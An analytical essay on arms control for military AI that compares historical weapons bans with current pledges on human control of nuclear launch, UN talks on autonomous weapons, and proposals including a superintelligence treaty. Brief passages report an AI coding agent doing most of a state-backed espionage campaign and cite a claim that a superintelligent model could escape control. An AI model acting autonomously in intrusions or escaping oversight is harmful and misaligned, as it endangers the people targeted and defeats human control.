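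The line the ban drew caused little trouble, because a bomb falling from an aircraft is easy to see and the phrase about "new methods" was broad enough to cover airplanes. The ban failed because aircraft became useful and its time limit made it easy to abandon. Leaving early required a year's notice, as under the Outer Space Treaty, but a government that waited until 1905 could leave by not renewing its promise.

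### Hostile use of the environment

The 1977 convention on environmental modification, usually called ENMOD, covers attempts to use natural processes as weapons, for instance by causing an earthquake or steering a hurricane. Almost none of this was possible when the negotiations began. *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a paper Guhin wrote for the White House in August 1974, reported that the only techniques in use or nearly ready were clearing certain fogs and altering rainfall to some extent.

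From 1966 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia so that rain would soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings on North Vietnamese supply routes. Guhin called the results "limited and unquantifiable". He considered weather modification a "weapon of opportunity" because it worked only if suitable clouds happened to appear where an army needed rain.

American officials considered three positions: no limits, a ban only on uses with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, or a ban on all hostile uses. The Joint Chiefs preferred no limits but thought the middle position would do no serious damage. The State Department and ACDA wanted the full ban. No agency wanted to restrict research.

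Kissinger told President Ford in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare* that the middle position would expose the United States to criticism for ruling out "only theoretically possible techniques" while still allowing those it had used. He recommended it anyway as an opening position. He wrote that the military case for keeping rainmaking was weak, but that other countries might be unable to detect its use on a battlefield. Ford agreed, and Kissinger informed the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 277*. The position formalized a lack of interest in the techniques it ruled out, and officials described it in almost those terms.

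The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Environmental Modification Convention in August 1975. The General Assembly approved the convention in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. It bans hostile uses of environmental modification that harm another party and have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". According to the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), the negotiators defined "widespread" as several hundred square kilometers and "long-lasting" as a period of months, or about a season.

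Those thresholds are lower than they sound. An area of 300 square kilometers is a square about 17 kilometers on a side, and any one of the three effects is enough. A rainmaking campaign on the scale of the one in Southeast Asia might therefore be unlawful today, despite Kissinger's description of what the American position would still allow. Guhin's paper listed "continuous and extended" changes to rainfall among the uses the middle position would rule out. Proving a violation would still be difficult, because the accuser would have to show that the rain was not natural.

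The US Senate approved ENMOD in 1979 by 98 votes to 0 (FAS, *Environmental Modification Convention*). The parties reviewed it in 1984 and again in 1992, when they agreed that hostile use of herbicides could also violate it. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third review, fewer than ten said yes. Jarose reports in *A Sleeping Giant* (2024) that critics call the convention a "toothless tiger" because no country developed artificial natural disasters as weapons. She argues that it also covers simpler methods, such as burning and poisoning.

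ENMOD therefore provides little evidence about whether such a ban can survive real demand. It shows, however, that negotiators can write a rule for a technology whose civilian and military versions are the same. An aircraft that seeds clouds for farmers may carry the same chemicals as one that floods an enemy's road. Because the rule applies to hostile use, cloud seeding for farmers is still allowed.

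### Lasers designed to blind

Lasers were already common when governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Surgeons and factories used them, and armies used them to measure distances and guide bombs. A Chinese state company was advertising the ZM-87, a portable laser meant to injure eyes. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser intended for use against enemy optics, but it could also blind people. The Pentagon canceled it in October 1995, the same month governments adopted the ban. Most weapons bans have followed use in war, and *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research organization Project Ploughshares, calls this one "a major exception".

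The protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions, but it protects only people who are not looking through binoculars or similar devices. Rangefinders, which can injure eyes by accident, and "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, remain lawful. Of two equally powerful lasers, one could therefore be legal and the other illegal, depending on what each was designed to do. The best evidence of a weapon's purpose may be its manual, its advertising or the way soldiers train with it.

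Vaynman and Volpe class laser weapons as easy to distinguish from civilian lasers. That may be true of a weapon on a truck, but a dazzler and a blinding laser are harder to tell apart, since the injury depends on power and distance. The ban on blinding lasers has held anyway. Scharre and Lamberth's earlier CNAS study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), attributes this partly to the ban's narrow scope, which leaves armies free to use dazzlers.

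The laser protocol is encouraging for AI in one respect. Lasers were in wide civilian use and many countries could make them, yet governments agreed to a lasting ban on blinding laser weapons. But blinding was a minor use that most armies did not need. The balloon declaration restricted a use that became central to war, although its boundary was clearer than the laser protocol's.

### Rockets and satellites were dual-use too

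The difference between space and AI is easy to exaggerate, because space technology also had both civilian and military uses. The rockets of the 1960s could launch a scientific satellite or destroy a city. Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, saw the Outer Space Treaty as a model for cooperation on AI, according to the news site Quartz. She praised its drafters for keeping to what governments could agree on, so that basic rules were in place before anyone landed on the Moon.

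Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1962 American intelligence estimate which found that the Soviet space program and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. Two years later the United States sought a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect both military and civilian launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Negotiators concluded the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 even though military and civilian rockets were still hard to tell apart. The treaty banned stationing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in space, so nobody had to decide whether a given rocket was civilian.

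Later talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed even though they also concerned outer space. In 1978 and 1979 the two governments discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States refused, calling the shuttle civilian, but could not prove that it would never attack a satellite. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

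A clear boundary was not enough, since orbit was as well defined in 1979 as in 1967. The 1967 ban also covered a distinctive object, the nuclear warhead, which has no civilian purpose in orbit, and breaking the ban required a launch that other countries could see. To that extent the objection is right, because governments can write a narrow rule for a dual-use technology. With AI, it is difficult to find something as distinctive as a warhead and an act as visible as a launch.

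Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms are already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s. This is a good argument against trying to close off AI as a whole, but a weaker one against banning a particular use. Engines were everywhere by 1914, yet Lamberth and Scharre note that governments had no trouble defining a submarine or an airplane. They argue that the early limits on those weapons failed because of how the weapons worked in battle.

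### Banning a use or a connection

The closest equivalent to the Outer Space Treaty would therefore be a ban on a particular use of AI, or on connecting software to a particular device, that doesn't restrict the underlying technology. The first kind of ban would forbid an act regardless of which software performs it. The second could forbid anyone from linking software to the controls that launch a nuclear weapon, for example.

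Both kinds of rule avoid some of the problems with regulating AI as a whole. A rule that software may not launch a weapon without a human decision applies equally to an advanced model and a simple timer, so nobody has to settle whether the software counts as AI. Civilian developers can continue their work unchanged. Fewer countries have to agree, because the rule needs only those that own the weapon.

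Checking compliance is still hard. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a rival probably could not see whether a government was obeying limits on AI in its nuclear command system. Other countries can observe a satellite when it passes overhead, but a government can hide a connection between AI and its command system.

Governments can sometimes make violations easier to detect by banning more than they object to. Several Cold War treaties covered whole classes of missile because outsiders could count missiles more easily than they could tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones could likewise ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. But this wider ban would require armies to give up a weapon they now rely on.

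Vaynman and Volpe recommend regulating behavior that other countries can observe. An agreement could, for example, specify how an uncrewed warship must act near other vessels, without mentioning its software. They acknowledge that governments could then respond only after a violation has done its damage. That may be tolerable for a ship that sails too close, but not for a nuclear launch. For uses that dangerous, governments would have to agree in advance not to connect AI to the weapons, and accept weak verification, at least at first. Such a promise is most likely to last if each government would be afraid to make that connection even without a treaty.

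## Early commitments on military AI

Four of the five recognized nuclear powers have said that people, not software, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These political statements have no legal force. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with military AI, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on them.

### Human control of nuclear launch

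In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however much AI its strategic systems used. That August, at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration included a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review in October.

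The word "informing" makes the joint promise broader than it may seem. Suppose software analyses radar data, reports an attack and recommends a response. A president who accepts the recommendation has made the decision, but people may have had little part in the analysis behind it. The three governments promised human involvement at that stage too, but they did not specify how much or promise to keep AI out of early warning. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI was spreading into early warning and reconnaissance, and that it was hard to say when people would lose control (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)).

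The United States also tried to get other countries to adopt the promise. In February 2023 it put similar wording into a draft political declaration on military AI, but the version that governments endorsed that November did not include it. At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty governments endorsed a document that contained the wording. China attended but did not endorse the document.

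China made its own statement two months later, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...", according to the White House statement quoted by Dawn. An official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

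The Lima wording is narrower than the joint promise of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Neither government gave up much by agreeing to it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither had feared that the other was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He called human control "a good place to start", as quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

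### From Lima to Shenzhen

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. In May 2026, before President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders reaffirm the commitment and perhaps go further. According to Chatham House, this could help the Non-Proliferation Treaty review then under way in New York, where a consensus was reportedly emerging.

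Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly when they met in Washington in September. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

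Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports the interview, does not mention nuclear weapons, although launching one would surely count as a major operation.

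The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers far more than the Lima statement but sets a weaker requirement. A person can be "involved" in an operation by approving a list of targets that nobody has time to check, which falls short of control. Bessent also did not say what makes an operation major. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

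Trump spoke only of "minimum guardrails" and said the two leaders "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations on the technology and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Russia took no part in the joint promise of 2022 or in either understanding between the United States and China. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which would be an obvious place to ask Russia for a matching statement.

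### The General Assembly on military AI

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. The resolution asked governments for their views and affirmed that international law applies to military AI. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States did not withdraw its promise of human control by voting no, but the vote suggests that it would rather describe its restraint in its own words than accept wording written mainly by countries without nuclear weapons. The two governments presumably opposed even a nonbinding text because they expected it to lead to further demands, as resolution 1884 eventually led to the Outer Space Treaty.

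### What the experts agreed on autonomous weapons

Countries negotiate over autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the countries that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

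In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording, quoted in a document from UNODA (2025), left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as governments commented on it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists five full or partial versions between March and September 2025.

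The experts agreed on a text in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. According to 日本時事新聞, the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and other technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and can kill. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The definition would therefore cover a drone that searches an area and chooses which vehicle to hit, but not a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has picked.

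The experts listed measures to help armed forces obey the existing laws of war. Responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine, and commanders should keep the weapons under responsible human command. Commanders should also set suitable limits on the types of target and on where and how long a weapon operates, and should be able to stop or disable it where feasible. Governments should guard against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too much.

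None of these commitments bans a weapon. The Red Cross complained that the experts had confirmed general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior users cannot predict. According to the Red Cross, a ban on the unpredictable weapons had broad support among the experts but did not make it into the final text.

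### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. They had several proposals to consider, and the outcome combined features of more than one.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
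| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The conference began badly when Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and nonbinding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft told the experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions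 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Løvold, who favors a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is mostly right, because each can still block a binding protocol in 2028. But the United States had asked for five years and a document that would definitely not be binding. It got two years, and whether the document will be binding was left open. The experts must also now write an instrument, while previously they only had to list what one might contain. Their next session begins on 1 March 2027.

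The final document does not list which governments objected to what, so accounts of the last night depend on people who were there or spoke to delegates. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Majorities can do more in the General Assembly than in the CCW. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

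### Who wants what

The United States argues that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. In a paper for the review conference, it wrote that governments could revise a nonbinding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. American policy has hardened since 2023, when the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It voted against the one in 2025.

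A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons, subject to senior review in many cases, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting another country.

Russia maintains that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Its delegation in Geneva reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

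China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they kill indiscriminately. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. If a weapon had to have all five characteristics to be banned, the Chinese proposal would mainly ban weapons that states had little interest in, and would leave China free to build almost anything it was likely to want.

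India voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in October 2026. It has called a binding treaty premature and prefers to keep the subject within the CCW, where every party has a veto. But the Non-Aligned Movement, to which India belongs, has called for urgent work on a binding agreement.

The seven governments that proposed a one-year deadline argued that the experts should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations rather than repeat old discussions first. The Red Cross agrees that the matter is urgent. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon or technology should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

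Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did for land mines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks they now have to. Japan's position shows the drawback. In 2024 its government said it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted countries with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbors' weapons unregulated. Such a treaty might still discourage outsiders by making the weapons disreputable, but it could not offer Japan the reciprocity that made the superpowers' early bans acceptable.

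### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has also refused limits from one of its suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use. The Pentagon still would not accept the restrictions, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security.

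The government made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

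The Pentagon's position resembles that of the Joint Chiefs in 1969, who had no plan to put nuclear weapons on the seabed but opposed promising not to. If anything, the Pentagon went further, since it was willing to fall out with a leading supplier over uses it said it did not want. This suggests that it strongly values keeping its options open, and perhaps expects to want some of those uses later.

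But the dispute with Anthropic is imperfect evidence of how the United States would view a treaty. The government objected partly to a private company having a say in military operations, and it could do so while still favoring the same limits in an agreement between states. The contract would also have restrained only the United States. Under a treaty, the United States would have received the same promise from China or Russia, and getting that promise from rivals is the main reason to give up a military option.

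### Compared with 1961 to 1967

The ban on orbiting weapons of mass destruction began as a unilateral statement and became a treaty a little over four years later. Promises about AI and nuclear launch have gone through some of the same stages, while the talks on autonomous weapons have developed differently.

| Step | Weapons in orbit | AI and nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
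| A leading power declares restraint | Gilpatric's speech, September 1962 | Statements by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | No comparable promise from the United States or Russia |
| Its main rival makes a matching statement | Gromyko, September 1963 | Xi with Biden, November 2024 | None |
| The General Assembly makes a request | Resolution 1884, October 1963, by acclamation | Resolution of late 2025, with the United States and Russia opposed | Several since 2023, the latest approved in committee by 163 to 5 |
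| The leading powers propose treaty texts | June 1966 | None | None |
| A treaty takes effect | October 1967 | None | None |

The Lima statement most resembles Gilpatric's speech. In both cases a government publicly gave up something it had no plan to do, without inspection or legal obligation. Gilpatric was more specific, because he denied that the United States had a program to put particular weapons in a particular place, where a large deployment would have been visible. Biden and Xi affirmed a principle, and outsiders have no obvious way to tell whether either country is following it. When the United States accepted resolution 1884, it planned to tell the General Assembly if it changed its mind. The published accounts of Lima and Shenzhen mention no such arrangement, so either government could abandon the principle without telling anyone.

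Nuclear launch still lacks a resolution that the nuclear powers support. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the substance first, and Mexico then introduced a text that reflected their agreement. This time other countries wrote the resolution separately from the powers' own statements. The United States and China could put the Lima sentence into a short draft and invite Russia, Britain and France to support it. The resolution would not be binding, but the Assembly could address it to all countries, including India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons. Other governments could also cite it, as American diplomats cited the 1963 resolution when the Soviet Union paraded its orbital rockets in 1965.

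Neither the United States nor Russia has said it will forgo even one type of autonomous weapon. The experts' text of September 2026 is closer to the General Assembly's declaration of legal principles of December 1963 than to resolution 1884, since it explains how governments should apply the law but prohibits no weapon. The superpowers led the Assembly's majority in 1963. On autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia, two of the countries whose restraint matters most, are now among the few voting against a large majority.

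It is too early to dismiss the nuclear promises because of slow progress. Two years after Gilpatric's speech, the ban on weapons in orbit was still only a resolution. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

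## Unfielded AI applications as candidates for an early ban

It is too late to ban some military uses of AI before they are fielded. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude, combined intelligence from hundreds of sources and recommended targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds. Israel has used similar targeting aids, called Gospel and Lavender, for years.

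People still review the recommendations but have little time to do so. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

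Drones that choose their own targets are at an earlier stage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that gas station, where its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that both armies use AI on a large scale only after an operator has chosen the target, and that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that choose their own targets.

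An earlier case is less certain. In a Ukrainian test in mid-2024, drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight (Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the account to a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry. Ukrainian forces also say that Russia is using a small drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets (Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*). If they are right, at least one such weapon is already fielded.

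Governments also use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about thirty companies and government bodies. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), the tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human help, and about four of the intrusions succeeded.

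### Authority to launch nuclear weapons

Governments could still ban some military uses of AI before anyone fields them. One candidate is letting software launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. No government is known to have given AI this authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to share this power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's leader, can order a launch.

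In the 1980s the Soviet Union fielded an older kind of automated system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if an American attack killed its leaders. Russia is believed to have kept it. Accounts differ on whether officers must approve the final step. If no approval is needed, a ban on all automatic launches would require Russia to change a system it already has.

Some governments may also see advantages in automation, because a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe if the leader making it can back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the public. In their War on the Rocks article, they report that automation made a Russian nuclear threat more credible and respondents more willing to give in. The effect appeared only in limited circumstances, and answering a survey is very different from facing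 a real crisis. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that the United States does not need an automated chain of command but Russia does.

Russia's public position is weaker than the American one. In 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, while Russia said only that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that spring without an agreed document, after negotiators had removed all mention of AI from the draft. On 4 December, 75 countries that reject nuclear weapons called for human control of them at a UN conference that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

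### Swarms that attack people

A ban on swarms could prohibit releasing 100 or more armed drones that coordinate with one another and attack people, unless a person approves each target. There is no public evidence that anyone has fielded such a swarm. The drone that killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six, but none of them transmitted radio signals, so they probably weren't coordinating.

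But armies may not be far from fielding one. The minicomputers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each, so a hundred of them would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, but the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants to change them. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. A NATO-backed Swedish drone has chosen its own target and hit it, using a map that people had drawn (Amir 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

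Commanders have good reasons to want these weapons. The enemy hunts drone pilots, and a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam. Some experts also told Kramer that weapons with AI could be safer than artillery shells, which cannot identify what they are about to hit.

The threshold of 100 drones is arbitrary, and an army could avoid the ban by releasing 99. A ban on any drone that selects people as targets would be clearer, but if the reports of the 2024 test are true, the ban would come after the first use. Investigators could find some violations by examining wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia they read the drone's code and learned what it had been trained to attack, but only because Russia had not encrypted the drone's computer.

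### Autonomous weapons in orbit

This ban would prohibit placing in orbit any weapon whose software can select and attack a target without a person approving the attack. No country is known to have such a weapon in orbit. The closest project is the American plan for Golden Dome interceptors.

A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes after launch. An interceptor meant to hit the missile while they are burning would leave a person almost no time to approve the attack, so its designers will be tempted to automate the decision. An officer might instead approve in advance the interception of any missile launched from a certain area during the next hour. The treaty would have to specify whether that counts as approving the attack.

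Countries have less need for weapons in orbit to destroy satellites than to defend against missiles. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that China in 2007 and India in 2019 launched anti-satellite weapons from the ground. But an interceptor on the ground is usually too far away to catch a missile just after launch.

Other countries can track a satellite but cannot see its software. A ban on all weapons in orbit would be easier to verify, but it would require the United States to give up a large part of Golden Dome.

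### Superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has proposed a treaty against artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, defines this as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under a related draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, parties shall not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. The ban would last until researchers had found adequate ways to manage the danger, which could take decades.

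Unlike the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, MIRI's proposal would also stop research that leads toward superintelligence, because its supporters expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. A rule against deploying it might come too late, since a finished model could escape control or be copied and spread.

No company has announced a superintelligent system, but existing models outperform specialists at some tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Because nobody can say exactly which model would be the first to be superintelligent, the draft limits the computing power used in training instead (MIRI's *Summary* (2026)).

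### The five conditions applied

The conditions are those that made it cheap to give up orbital bombs and seabed launchers.

| Condition | Launch authority | Swarms | Autonomous weapons in orbit | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constituency | Mostly met: no armed service openly asks for it | Not met: drone makers and armies at war want more autonomy | Not met: Golden Dome has contractors and a budget | Not met: AI companies have invested heavily in more capable models |
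| Other weapons do the job | Mostly met: missile submarines can retaliate after a first strike | Partly met: artillery and piloted drones do similar work but need crews nearby or radio links | Partly met: ground-launched weapons can hit satellites but not most missiles just after launch | Not met: nothing else would offer the same abilities |
| No clear lead expected | Mostly met: any nuclear power could automate a launch | Probably met: the parts are cheap and both sides in Ukraine are testing them | Not met: the United States launches far more satellites than its rivals | Not met: American companies lead, and a lead might prove permanent |
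| Clear line | Mostly met: a rule can cover all automation, so nobody has to define AI | Not met: the number of drones is arbitrary and "approval" is vague | Partly met: orbit is easy to define, but autonomy is not | Not met: nobody knows how much computing power is too much |
| Visible violations | Not met: the connection would be inside a secret command system | Partly met: wreckage can show autonomy, but only after an attack | Partly met: others can track the satellite but not inspect its code | Partly met: large data centers are visible, but smaller ones may eventually be enough |

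AI authority to launch nuclear weapons comes closest to meeting the conditions for an early ban. Its main weakness as a candidate is that a ban would be hard to verify. Verification matters more here than it did for orbital bombs in the 1960s, because a single faulty connection to launch controls could start a nuclear war.

### A draft ban on launch authority

A one-sentence ban might read:

> No party shall allow an automated system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to send an order that launches one, unless a person with authority to refuse has ordered that launch after the event that prompted it.

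The sentence uses the term "automated system" because a simple timer could be as dangerous as an advanced model. The words "send an order" cover a system that tells missile crews or other machines to fire. The last few words prohibit a leader from approving a launch in advance and leaving its timing to the machine. A missile may still steer itself once a person has ordered its launch.

| System | Does the draft ban it? | What an inspector could see |
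|---|---|---|
| Perimeter-type system with no crew | Yes | The equipment, if the owner revealed where it was |
| The same system with a crew that can refuse | No | The crew and their controls, but not necessarily a hidden bypass |
| AI warning system that only reports attacks | No | Whether a cable connects it to launch controls, but not every possible link |
| AI adviser whose advice is always followed | No | A person giving the order |

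In most accounts of Perimeter, leaders switch the system on during a crisis. Its sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions, and it checks whether it can still reach the high command. If it detects an attack and gets no answer, a rocket flies over the country and broadcasts launch orders to the missiles below. A fully automatic version would break the ban, because leaders would have switched it on before the attack that prompted the launch.

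The draft would allow a version with officers in a bunker only if they could refuse to launch. If their standing orders required them to launch whenever the sensors indicated an attack, they would have no decision to make, and the draft would ban the system. An inspector would therefore need to read those orders as well as visit the bunker. Russia would have strong reasons to refuse such an inspection, since a system meant to survive a first strike is much less useful if the enemy knows where it is.

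However, governments might disclose one kind of violation themselves. A government that automated its forces to make its threats more believable would have to tell its rivals, because a completely secret system would not frighten them. It could still hide the technical details.

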